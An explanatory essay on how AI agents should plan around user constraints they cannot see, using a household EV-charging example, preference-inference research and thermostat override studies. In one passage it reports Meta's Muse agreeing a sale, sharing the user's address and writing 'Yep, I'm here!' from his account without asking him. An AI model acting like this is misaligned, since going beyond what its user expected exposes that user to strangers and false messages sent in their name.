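# How AI agents should act when users have constraints the agent cannot observe

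## What an unobserved constraint is

An AI agent is a system that chooses or carries out actions on a user's behalf, such as moving a meeting, paying a bill or starting a washing machine. To do this well, it needs to know what the user wants and what the user is able to do. An unobserved constraint is a fact that rules out an option for the user and that the agent cannot read, sense or look up. Examples include medical equipment that has to stay on, a second job, or a rent payment due tomorrow. An agent that doesn't know about the constraint plans as though the option were available.

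In an invented example, two adults share an older electric car. One of them drives it home at 6 p.m. and plugs it in, and someone starts the washer-dryer at about the same time. Electricity costs 40 cents a kilowatt-hour from 4 to 9 p.m., 25 cents from 9 p.m. to midnight and 15 cents after midnight. The residents connect an agent to the smart meter, the charger and the washer-dryer, and tell it to cut the electricity bill. The car takes 10 kilowatt-hours each evening and the laundry 4, so the agent schedules both to start after midnight, which would save 3.50 dollars a night.

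The other resident works nights at a hospital and leaves in the car at 11 p.m., but none of the data the agent reads includes this. The meter shows high consumption from 6 p.m. until about 7:30 and very little afterward, and the readings would be the same whether the charged car stayed in the drive all night or left at 11. Under the agent's plan, the night worker finds the battery nearly empty at 11, and the charger switches on an hour later, when the car is gone.

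The 11 p.m. departure is a *constraint*, a fact that makes an option impossible for the user or so burdensome that no ordinary benefit would justify it. Most household constraints are of the second kind, because few things in a household are strictly impossible. The night worker could take a taxi there and back for, say, 60 dollars, or miss the shift and lose 180 dollars in pay. Moving the car's charging saves 2.50 dollars a night, so the taxi would cancel 24 nights of savings and the missed shift 72. The same person might skip work without hesitation to take a child to the emergency room. Whether something counts as a constraint therefore depends on the size of the benefits on offer, and an agent can offer only small ones by rescheduling appliances.

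*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) similarly distinguishes hard constraints, which an agent must never break, from soft ones. It also sorts constraints by whether they forbid an action, a state of affairs, or any feature of what happens, a category that includes the first two. "Do not charge after midnight" forbids an action, and an agent could obey it by never charging the car. The night worker needs a constraint that forbids a state, which is the car not having enough charge at 11 p.m.

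A *preference* is how a user ranks the options open to them. Charging at 6 p.m. and charging at 9 p.m. both leave the car ready by 11, but the resident who drives it home might prefer to have it full by dinner in case of an errand. Saving $1.50 a night by waiting until 9 might well outweigh that preference, while no saving on the bill would outweigh the need to have the car ready for the shift.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) draws the boundary between constraints and preferences differently. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Its method treats hard limits shared by everyone under observation as constraints, and whatever varies from person to person as preference. This suits a group of people moving through one building, but it would probably misclassify the night shift in the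 household example as a preference, because the shift binds only one worker.

The *choice set* is the options a person actually had, as opposed to those the agent assumes they had. For charging the car, it is narrow. The other resident drives to the office at 8 a.m., soon after the night worker gets back, so the car is at home and free to charge only between 6 and 11 p.m. A charge takes a little under an hour and a half, so it can start any time from 6 to roughly 9:30. *Flexibility* is how far a user can change the time, amount or place of an activity without serious cost. Charging can start up to about three and a half hours after 6 p.m., but no earlier than 6. The amount is almost fixed, because the battery is worn and a half charge would strand one of the two drivers. The place might be flexible, if the hospital car park has chargers. Both residents believe the laundry can wait until morning.

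### The error is in the feasible set

Engineers usually write a planning problem of this kind as a maximization. The agent scores every option by its benefit and picks the highest-scoring one from a set of feasible options:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \in \hat{F}} B(x)$$

Here B(x) is the benefit of option x, in this case the money saved, and F̂ is the set of options the agent assumes the user can take. The set of options the user can actually take, F, may differ, and the formula does not include a check that the two sets match.

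In the household example, F̂ contains every start time in the day. Midnight scores 2.50 dollars, 9 p.m. scores 1.50 and 6 p.m. scores zero, so the agent picks midnight. But F ends at about 9:30 p.m., so its best option is 9 p.m. B is correct, since the residents do want a lower bill and the agent has the tariff and the arithmetic right. A better price forecast or a more precise model of how much the residents care about money would not change the agent's choice. Versions of this error have occurred with remote-controlled thermostats, shift-scheduling software and savings prompts.

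When F̂, the set of options the agent believes are available, is too large, a more thorough search can make the agent's choice worse. It covers more options the user cannot take, and some of those will score very well because the score leaves out whatever makes them unusable. If a household has passed up what looks like an easy saving every night for months, inattention is one plausible explanation, but another is that somebody in the household cannot take the saving.

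F̂ can also be too small. Suppose the night worker cancels the midnight charge and the agent concludes that the car must always charge at 6 p.m. Nobody misses a shift, but the household gives up the 1.50 dollars a night, or nearly 550 dollars a year, that it would save by starting at 9.

For a single night, the agent could reach the same answer without a separate constraint by subtracting 180 dollars from the score of any plan that leaves the car empty at 11 p.m. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping constraints separate because a simple goal plus a few hard limits often describes behaviour more compactly than one elaborate goal. They start from a known environment and a known goal and look for the constraints that would make the observed behaviour most likely. Part of their test data records people walking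 around an obstacle. If the map omits the obstacle, the detour looks like an odd preference for curved paths, when the walkers are simply taking a sensible way across. Separate constraints also make the agent easier to update, because when the hospital changes the roster, it can drop one constraint and keep everything it has learned about the residents' wishes.

Real limits come in degrees, as the taxi example shows, and this is the argument against a clean separation. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) accounts for this with a method that distinguishes constraints by how bad the consequences of violating them are. This refinement is useful, but it doesn't help the agent in the household example, because a constraint must be in the model before the method can weight it.

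### Four reasons for the same refusal

Suppose the agent schedules the car to charge at midnight, and at 7 p.m. a resident cancels the schedule and starts the charger by hand. An *override* is a user's reversal of an action the agent has taken or scheduled. This override could have at least four different causes, and the agent's log entry would be the same for each.

The user may be rejecting midnight because the car leaves at 11, a constraint the agent cannot observe. The agent should then rule out midnight, stop suggesting it, and look for the best remaining time. Offering a larger saving is useless, and slightly insulting to someone whose wages depend on the car.

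It could be a preference for a full car by dinner. In that case, the agent should mention the size of the saving, because the resident may not know that waiting until 9 p.m. saves $1.50 a night. The resident may then accept or decline. An agent that mistook this preference for a constraint would never raise the subject again.

A third possibility is that the resident refused by mistake. The notification gave the new time as 12 a.m., and the resident read that as noon, when the car is at the office. Assuming nobody works nights, no constraint rules out midnight, and the resident would like the plan if they understood it. The agent should restate the time plainly and let them decide again. If it instead stores the refusal as a fact about the household, it will treat a brief misreading as a permanent rule.

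The last is distrust. Perhaps the charger failed to start one night last month and the resident had to take the bus. They understand the plan and don't object to charging at midnight, but they doubt the car will be charged in the morning. More explanation does little good, because it comes from the system they doubt. It may help to give them a record of what the agent has done, a trial on something harmless such as the towels, and a manual switch that always works.

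These causes can occur together, and one can produce another. If an agent keeps proposing midnight to a night worker, offering a slightly larger saving each time, it will end up facing the worker's distrust as well as the constraint. The worker may then refuse even a good proposal, such as 9 p.m.

### How a constraint stays hidden

A designer cannot give the agent a complete list of constraints in advance. *Bayesian Constraint Inference* points out that writing out every constraint by hand is slow and error-prone. Some constraints also depend on the particular user, so nobody can specify them before that user arrives. The agent has to learn of them, and how it can do so depends on where the information is.

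Some constraints are in a record the agent may consult, such as a roster the hospital emails or a shared calendar where the night worker keeps shifts. By the strict definition, these constraints don't count as unobserved, because the agent can read them, and it should do so before planning. But if the shifts are in one resident's calendar and only the other resident has connected theirs, the agent cannot see the shifts, so the constraint is unobserved.

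The user knows about other constraints but has not mentioned them. People who ask for a lower bill do not mention their working hours because it does not occur to them that those hours are relevant. In a shared household, the constraint may also apply to someone other than the person who set up the agent. Asking the right resident will usually reveal this kind of constraint, but the agent still has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption.

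Users also choose to keep some constraints private. The night shift might be a second job that breaches the terms of the first. The reason the power must stay on might be a medical device that the user does not want in a company's database. A direct question can get no answer or a false one, and pressing the user is itself harmful. The agent can still plan correctly if the user can just say "the car must be full by 11", because it rarely needs to know the reason for a limit.

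Constraints that nobody has noticed yet are the hardest to find. Both residents sincerely agree that the laundry can run after midnight. At 10:30 p.m. on Thursday, the night worker looks for a clean uniform and finds it unwashed in the machine, which is set to run at the cheap rate. Under the old routine the uniform was always dry by 8 p.m., so nobody had asked when it needed to be dry. This deadline was not recorded anywhere, and if asked directly, the residents would have given an honest but wrong answer. They discovered it only when the new schedule missed it, which is a reason to bring out such conflicts where they do little harm, for instance by showing the residents a concrete timetable for Thursday before running it.

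### Agents that act without review

When an agent only makes suggestions, the user filters out the impossible ones, and a wrong assumption wastes a few seconds of reading. When it acts first, the user discovers the mistake only afterwards. Personal agents moved a good way towards acting first in the autumn of 2026. Meta's Muse, launched in September, books, buys and negotiates for its users, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. OpenAI followed later that month with Dots, whose jobs include scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, depending on which accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended them from its $100 monthly plan to its $20 one, as Forlini (2026) described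 in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

Some of the advertised uses are similar to the household's. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, its announcement of that wider release, describes a Dot catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. It also describes a Dot spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts, where a volunteer too might have a night job that the Dot doesn't know about.

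Both companies have added checks. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through Wallet, the payment feature in ChatGPT, need the user's approval, and that a new activity view lets users stop or redirect work in progress. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can write and a separate check that runs before a Dot acts. A rule helps with a constraint the user has thought of and is willing to write down, but it would not have saved the uniform.

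A plan can pass an agent's permission checks and still be impossible for the user to carry out. In late September, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, as Sataua (2026) recounted in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*. Robb was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb had supplied the address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace replies, but he expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. A Meta executive said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls". That may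 be accurate, but the setting only recorded what Muse was allowed to send, not whether Robb could be home that night, and Muse arranged the pickup without asking him.

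## Why behaviour alone does not reveal constraints

To avoid asking questions, agents often try to infer what users want from their past behaviour. This reasoning comes from the economic idea of revealed preference, that someone who chooses one option when another is available probably prefers it. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to sequences of actions. Both approaches require knowing what the person turned down as well as what they chose. A charging log records only what they chose, so the agent has to assume what they turned down.

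### From choices to preferences

The usual model treats people as noisily rational. They tend to pick what suits them best, and they slip more often when the options are close. Researchers call it the Boltzmann model, because it borrows its form from statistical physics. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use it to study what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. When each option has a certain outcome, the model is

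$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r_\theta(c'))}$$

Here c is the option the person picks, and C is the choice set. θ (theta) is one hypothesis about what the person values, and r_θ(c) is the reward, or score, that option c gets under that hypothesis. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

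After seeing a choice, the agent updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid c, C) \propto P(c \mid \theta, C) \, P(\theta)$$

P(θ) is the prior, the agent's belief in the hypothesis before it saw the choice. The left-hand side is the posterior, its belief afterwards. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. This rule is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the act of switching a robot off.

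C appears in both formulas. The agent cannot see the person's real choice set, so it puts in its own version.

### Three evenings at 6 p.m.

In a simplified version of the household's charging decision, the car can start charging at 6 p.m. or midnight, and the resident is either a "saver" or a "convenience lover". A saver gains 1 from midnight and 0 from 6 p.m., while a convenience lover gains 1 from 6 p.m. and 0 from midnight. The agent gives each type a prior of 50% and sets β to 2. The car then starts charging at 6 p.m. three evenings in a row.

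If both times were open, a convenience lover would pick 6 p.m. with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and a saver with probability 12%. Each 6 p.m. start therefore multiplies the agent's odds that the user is a convenience lover by e², about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the agent is 88% sure of this after one evening, 98% after two and 99.75% after three.

But the car leaves at 11, and if 6 p.m. was the only possible start time, the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula are equal, so both kinds of resident start then with probability 1. The three evenings therefore provide no information about what the residents value, and the right answer is still 50%, as it would be after three hundred more evenings. The agent that is 99.75% sure may stop offering savings to people who badly want them.

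An obvious repair is to let a constraint compete as an explanation. Suppose the agent gives a 20% prior to "constrained", meaning that only 6 p.m. is possible, and 40% each to a saver and a convenience lover who have both times open. A constrained resident produces three 6 p.m. starts with certainty, a convenience lover with probability 0.88³, or about 0.683, and a saver with probability 0.12³, or about 0.0017. The posterior for "constrained" is

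$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.683 + 0.4 \times 0.0017} \approx 0.42$$

The probability that the household is constrained therefore rises from 20% to about 42%, but a preference for convenience is still the more likely explanation, at 58%. The repair does improve the agent's estimate of what the residents want. If a constrained household is as likely to want savings as not, the probability that this one wants them is now about 21%, up from 0.25%.

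Even with more evenings of data, the conclusion here depends on an assumption about how careless people are, which cannot be checked from the log. With β at 2, thirty evenings in a row raise the probability of "constrained" to 96%. All the evidence separating it from convenience comes from the absence of slips, because under the model a user motivated by convenience would let the car wait until midnight about one night in eight. With β at 5, such slips would happen about once in 150 nights, and the same thirty evenings leave "constrained" at 38%.

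### When the agent assumes the wrong options

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error choice set misspecification. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet wrongly infers that they like flashy wrapping and paying more.

A robot's errors about which options a human has can be classified by two features: how the robot's assumed set of options relates to the human's real set, and whether the human could choose the best option in either set. Class names begin with A if the human could choose that option and with B if only the robot's assumed set contained it. The classification excludes cases where the human picks something the robot thought impossible, since the robot can then detect its error and fall back on safe behaviour.

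To compare the classes, they simulated a human and a robot in four 20-by-20 grids, some of whose squares contain lava. Each run starts in the upper-left corner, with a goal in the lower right, and lasts at most 35 steps. The true reward combines lava, the goal and a penalty for each step, and the robot has to infer how much lava and steps matter. The simulated human demonstrates the best route in their choice set. The robot then forms one belief from that set and another from its mistaken version of the set, and acts on each. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the mistaken belief instead of the correct one, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help. Overconfidence means the mistaken belief is narrower than the correct one.

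| Class | What the robot assumes | Best option open to the human? | Mean regret | Typical lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the human's options | Yes | 0.04 | Overconfident |
| A2 | All of the human's options and others | Yes | −0.04 | Underconfident |
| A3 | A set that partly overlaps the human's | Yes | −0.001 | Overconfident |
| B2 | All of the human's options and others | No | 0.228 | Underconfident |
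| B3 | A set that partly overlaps the human's | No | 2.059 | Unclear |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. Swapping the two sets in an A1 case produces an A2 case with the opposite result, so the A1 and A2 results mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if the human would pick the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order. This is reassuring only if errors run in both directions, but an agent that assumes every hour on the tariff is open to the user makes them in only one.

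In the worst case, B3, regret reached 24.7 in one run. This case arises when the human's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the human has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains that route along with shorter ones that have less lava, so the robot concludes that the human prefers long routes through lava. This cannot happen in class B2 as long as the human has at least two options, because the robot's set then includes whatever the human rejected as worse.

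A night worker who wants savings is a B2 case with only one real option, so that protection does not apply. The agent assumes the worker could choose between two times. Because 6 p.m. is the worse of the two for saving money, the agent wrongly concludes that the worker does not want savings. Having only one option also explains the agent's overconfidence. The agent can learn nothing about preferences when the worker had no choice, so it should keep its prior belief, and any confidence it gains is too much. Assuming extra options does not always lead to overconfidence, however. In the grids, both classes where the robot made this assumption leaned towards underconfidence.

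A small change to the household example shows how that can happen. Suppose the resident can choose 6 p.m. or 9 p.m., but not midnight. The 9 p.m. option scores 0.6 for a saver, in line with its share of the midnight saving, and 0.4 for a convenience lover. If the resident picks 9 p.m., an agent that knows the two real options becomes 77% sure after one evening that the resident is a saver. An agent that thinks midnight was also available becomes only 57% sure, because it expects a saver to choose midnight.

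Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, because in their results this makes the benign A2 cases more likely and B3 cases less likely. This is sensible advice for interpreting choices among several real options, though their results come from random choice sets and tiny grids. The advice does not justify acting as though the user could take every option in the set.

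### Why more data may not help

Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour would not reveal what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by modelling a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if it does so by ignoring the reward function and always producing that behaviour. The household's 6 p.m. starts could come from someone who values convenience and plans well, a saver who reliably picks the wrong time, or someone who wants nothing and acts from habit.

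Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, the natural formal test, does not rule out the last two, even though most people would discard them as contrived. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into one of the contrived explanations, so these are among the shortest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so a person's true wishes and their exact opposite are about equally simple. A realistic account of human biases takes far more code, though they argue for this last claim rather than prove it.

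People infer one another's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which people could not have learned from observation alone. An agent needs similar assumptions. Assuming that people rarely act against their own interests rules out the saver who always picks the wrong time. It does not show whether a user starts at 6 p.m. out of convenience or because of a constraint, since that choice is sensible in both cases. The proof also assumes that the observer knows exactly which actions are possible, so an agent that cannot observe a constraint faces a further unknown.

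Research on learning constraints has the same problem. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints produce identical behaviour, so its method assumes the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) makes the same assumption, and Scobee and Sastry likewise assumed a known goal. In the household example, an agent that assumes everyone is a saver and keeps the 20% prior on a constraint would be 99% sure there is one after three evenings, even if the residents simply liked charging at 6.

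### What economists do about missing choice sets

Economists met the problem decades ago in data on commuting and shopping. A survey by Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, traces the most popular remedy to Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*. The analyst gives each possible choice set a probability and averages over them:

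$$P(c \mid \theta) = \sum_{C} P(C) \, P(c \mid \theta, C)$$

The calculation with the 20% prior is a very small case of this. In *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987) interpreted the probabilities as the effect of random constraints. The difficulty is that each possible set of options needs a probability, and 24 hourly start times give nearly 17 million sets.

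Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, avoid guessing those probabilities. They assume only that everyone has at least some known number of options, and they compute the range of preferences consistent with the data rather than a single answer. The minimum has to be two or more, because if everybody might have had just one option, the choices give no information about preferences, as with the 6 p.m. starts.

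The study applied its method to 111,890 American households choosing a deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves) for car collision insurance. The insurer offered $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. Going from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by the same amount as going from $200 to $250. A household willing to bear $100 more risk for that discount should also be willing to bear another $50 for the same discount, so under the model $200 is almost never the best choice. Yet 15.2% of households chose it. Their choice would make sense if $100 or $250 was missing from the options they chose between.

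Barseghyan and colleagues found that the insurance choices of at least 76% of households could be explained only if those households were choosing from fewer than all five deductibles. This result assumes that every household had at least three of the five options and that the number it had did not depend on its attitude to risk. It also depends on their model of how people weigh risks. The figure does not show how many households were short of money, because some may have lacked the cash for a large deductible while others may have overlooked an option or never heard of it from the sales agent.

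Allowing for shortened menus also changed the estimates of people's risk aversion. The average household might pay as little as $62 above the expected loss to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. An earlier estimate from Israeli car insurance, which assumed that everyone had a full menu, implies a figure of $267. Some apparent caution may therefore reflect a lack of options, much as the night worker appears to prefer convenience.

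Preferences and options can also have a common cause. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example of unobserved limits on available money, which may affect both what people want and what they can choose. An agent that treats preferences and options as independent could make mistakes with the households that most want a lower bill, if those households also have the fewest options.

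### What would settle it

The most direct solution is to get information about the choice set itself. Barseghyan and colleagues review some studies that used stock records from vending machines or surveys of which brands shoppers knew. Similarly, a household agent could check the hospital roster or ask the residents, though it must decide separately whether a question is worth the interruption.

Another source of evidence is a change that makes an option more or less attractive without affecting whether it is possible. Suppose that, after the three evenings, midnight power is so cheap for one night that even a convenience lover scores midnight at 3 and 6 p.m. at 1. Such a person would have only a 2% chance of starting at 6. If the car charges at 6 anyway, the probability that the residents are constrained rises from 42% to about 98%, assuming they noticed the offer. Abaluck and Adams (2017),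 in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use the fact that when people weigh up every option, their responses to changes in different options are symmetrical. This symmetry breaks when a change affects which options people consider at all. In a laboratory experiment, Abaluck and Adams used only final choices to recover both people's preferences and the chance that they had considered each option.

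Repeated choices can also help. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) shows that at least three choices per person can be enough to recover how choice sets and preferences are distributed across a population. Each person's set must stay the same over time, and every option in it must have some chance of being chosen, which is the same as the assumption about slips. There must also be either few possible sets or many observations of each person. The result doesn't apply to the three evenings, because they come from one household and it requires data from many.

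Crawford and colleagues explain that if a person's choice set has not shrunk, everything they chose in the past is still possible, so an analyst can estimate preferences from those options alone. Analysts can also pool the choices of people who face the same options, but this would mislead an agent that added midnight to the night worker's options because the neighbours charge then. A household's own record shows the agent which times have worked, though not whether an untried time such as 9 p.m. would work.

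### What an override adds

A resident who has started charging their car at 6 p.m. three times might simply plug it in out of habit when they get home, having never looked at the tariff. If the agent then schedules charging for midnight and the resident cancels, habit becomes a poor explanation, because someone who didn't mind when the car charged would have let the schedule run.

The Boltzmann model treats cancelling as a choice between two options, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* models switching off a robot the same way, as a choice between halting it and letting it continue. With the household's numbers, a constrained resident cancels the midnight charge almost every time, a convenience lover 88% of the time and a saver 12%. The probabilities are the same for another 6 p.m. start, so an override on the fourth evening raises the probability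 of "constrained" only from 42% to 45%. Misreading and distrust, which the model leaves out, would also lead a resident to cancel. The override rates that utilities measure on remote-controlled thermostats are ambiguous for the same reasons.

Leaving a schedule alone is also evidence, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work that learns from both interventions and their absence. If a resident knew about a midnight charge and let it stand, the constraint almost certainly did not apply that night. But the night worker may be on a ward with their phone in a locker. An agent that treats silence as consent is guessing that objecting was one of the user's options.

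An agent can learn more from several overrides considered together than from each considered separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues this for people pushing a robot arm onto a better path. If the residents cancel midnight, cancel 10 p.m. and accept 9 p.m. without complaint, the agent has good reason to suspect a deadline and a rough idea of when it falls. It still has to decide when else that deadline applies. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend each intervention to a number of future steps, assuming the person would step in again. They find that extending it further covers more risky situations but mislabels more of them. In the household, the agent would make this kind of mistake if it applied the deadline on the worker's night off, when midnight would be fine.

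An agent may be able to notice when none of its explanations fits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot can do this by estimating β along with the person's goals instead of fixing it in advance. If β is low under every hypothesis, the person's behaviour looks random whatever they might want, which suggests that the robot's list lacks the real reason. In their example, someone pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can also fit quite well. In the household, "convenience lover" fits a run of 6 p.m. starts perfectly, so the estimate of β rises and the agent gets no sign that its explanation is wrong. The agent is more likely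 to detect the problem once the log includes nights off. If the car then charges at midnight on some nights and at 6 p.m. on others, neither "saver" nor "convenience lover" explains the pattern, and the agent has a reason to ask what differs between those nights.

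## Evidence from automated demand response

*Demand response* means changing electricity use when the grid is strained or power is expensive, through either price signals or remote control of devices. According to *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, 2026), utilities were fitting remote switches to air conditioners as early as the 1970s and turned to internet-connected thermostats from the mid-2000s. A connected thermostat normally lets residents undo the utility's change, and it records when they do. These programmes therefore have years of data on what people do when an automated tool assumes they can be flexible.

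### What happens during a thermostat event

A demand response event begins when the utility expects high prices or a strained grid. The utility, or a company working for it, sends a schedule to the thermostat manufacturer's servers, which relay it to each device. The thermostat then raises its *setpoint*, the indoor temperature at which the air conditioner switches on. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* reports that the increase can be 2 to 6°F and last for hours, regardless of what the occupants find comfortable. Some programmes precool the house first, lowering it below its usual temperature.

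Raising the setpoint from 74°F to 78°F stops the air conditioner, and the house slowly warms. Suppose an uncooled house closes 7% of the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature every hour. It reaches 78°F in just under three hours on a 95°F day, and in just under two on a 105°F day. The air conditioner then restarts to hold the house at 78°F. The resident can put up with the heat until the event ends or override it by turning the setpoint back down. Liddell and colleagues explain that restarts and overrides both reduce the savings, which by the fourth hour may be only a fraction of those in the first. After the event, the air conditioners run harder than usual to bring the houses back to their normal temperature.

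The slow warming also affects who overrides and when. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) examined overrides in Ontario in the summer before its experiment. The house was close to its residents' preferred temperature until the last minutes before an override, when the gap widened sharply. Motion sensors also picked up more movement just before the override, so some residents had probably just come home to a warm house. People who stay out until the event is over never have to decide whether to override.

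### How often people override

The most cited figure comes from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021), which analysed data from 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event started at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. Residents overrode the thermostat changes 12.9% of the time, and the programmes lost a similar share of the demand reduction they had expected.

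Other figures vary. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 14.8% for California, taken from the same study. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that overrides eliminated nearly half of the possible reduction, and that the size of the setpoint change helped predict when people would override. A rate measured under one programme's rules and weather does not reliably predict the rate in another.

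Sarran and colleagues used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by the factor that best separates overrides from non-overrides. The most important factors were how often the household normally changed its setpoint, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and the household's previous experience of demand response. The effects of heat and duration are consistent with the warming example. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) studied about 5,000 US households and found that past overrides again predicted later ones, and that semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates.

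A utility could use such predictions to avoid adjusting the thermostats in some homes without learning why the occupants override the changes. But the models contain only what the thermostat measures and what its owner entered during set-up. An illness that makes heat dangerous and a preference for cold rooms would both appear in them as a habit of overriding.

### Sixty-three homes in California

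Utility evaluations seldom report how individual thermostats responded. Bourg and colleagues recorded this in field tests that the energy company Olivine ran for CalFlexHub, a California research programme administered by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Between February 2023 and July 2025, they sent 54 events to 75 thermostats of two brands in 63 homes. They offer the results only as guidance for larger studies because the tests covered so few homes.

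Their records distinguish residents who opted out partway through an event from thermostats that rejected the signal at the start. A thermostat rejected a cooling event if it was switched off or in heating mode, and one brand also had a permanent hold setting that blocked outside control. Almost all the thermostats that kept rejecting signals seemed to belong to people who adjusted them by hand. One resident interviewed by researchers turned the thermostat off when the house didn't need cooling. On hotter days, rejections fell and more thermostats completed the event, while the opt-out rate held steady. So a rejected signal is often poor evidence of whether the household could have coped with a warmer afternoon, and an agent that counted every rejection as a refusal would overestimate how inflexible households are.

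The tests also cast doubt on whether precooling helps residents. Utility reports often claim that it keeps people comfortable and reduces opt-outs, but Bourg and colleagues found no persuasive evidence for this in the reports they reviewed. On summer test days with precooling, fewer thermostats completed the event and slightly more residents opted out, nearly all of them after the precooling had stopped. Residents told interviewers that they noticed the later warmth more when the house had started out colder, and one described a "larger than typical temperature swing". Those who opted out tended to set the thermostat about a degree cooler than it had been before the event. Precooling did seem to preserve more of the savings in the third hour, so a utility might still want it for that reason.

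In spring 2025 the team tried a scheme that followed the price of electricity more closely than the simpler ones. It changed the setpoint every hour, with larger increases when power cost more. The scheme relied on residents tolerating repeated changes and messages, with up to seven notifications during one control period. No thermostat completed the whole set of signals on any test day, and the team left the season out of its energy results. Bourg and colleagues think the constant notifications wore people out. Mild spring weather may have contributed, since a thermostat that isn't in cooling mode rejects a cooling signal.

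Researchers from the University of California, Davis interviewed nine of the participants. Those with the first brand had never used a smart thermostat, and none of them recalled seeing a notice that an event was coming or under way. They could override an event at any time, but some may not have known that one was happening.

### A trial in which few people objected

Blonz and colleagues ran a much larger test and came to a more favourable view of automation. In August 2019 the thermostat company Ecobee invited a random 1,319 of 2,133 Ontario households to install a software update called Eco+. One of its features raised the cooling setpoint on weekdays between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., when electricity was most expensive. In households that turned the feature on because of the invitation, the setpoint rose by an average of 1.7°F and the air conditioner ran 88% less during those hours. The indoor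 temperature moved only about 0.2°F further from what residents preferred, counting only the hours when someone was moving about at home. These households saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

Blonz and colleagues found that households overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days. They conclude that people seem willing to accept a little discomfort to save money, and the evidence supports this. Of the 2,133 households, 1,649 overrode their thermostat at some point, so most knew how. Users could also make the feature weaker or stronger with a slider from 1 to 5. Of the 318 who moved it from their first choice, 55% chose more comfort and 45% chose more savings. The company offered the update as an ordinary product, so users did not know they were in an experiment. An agent that treated all these households as constrained would have given up savings that most of them could have had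 with very little discomfort.

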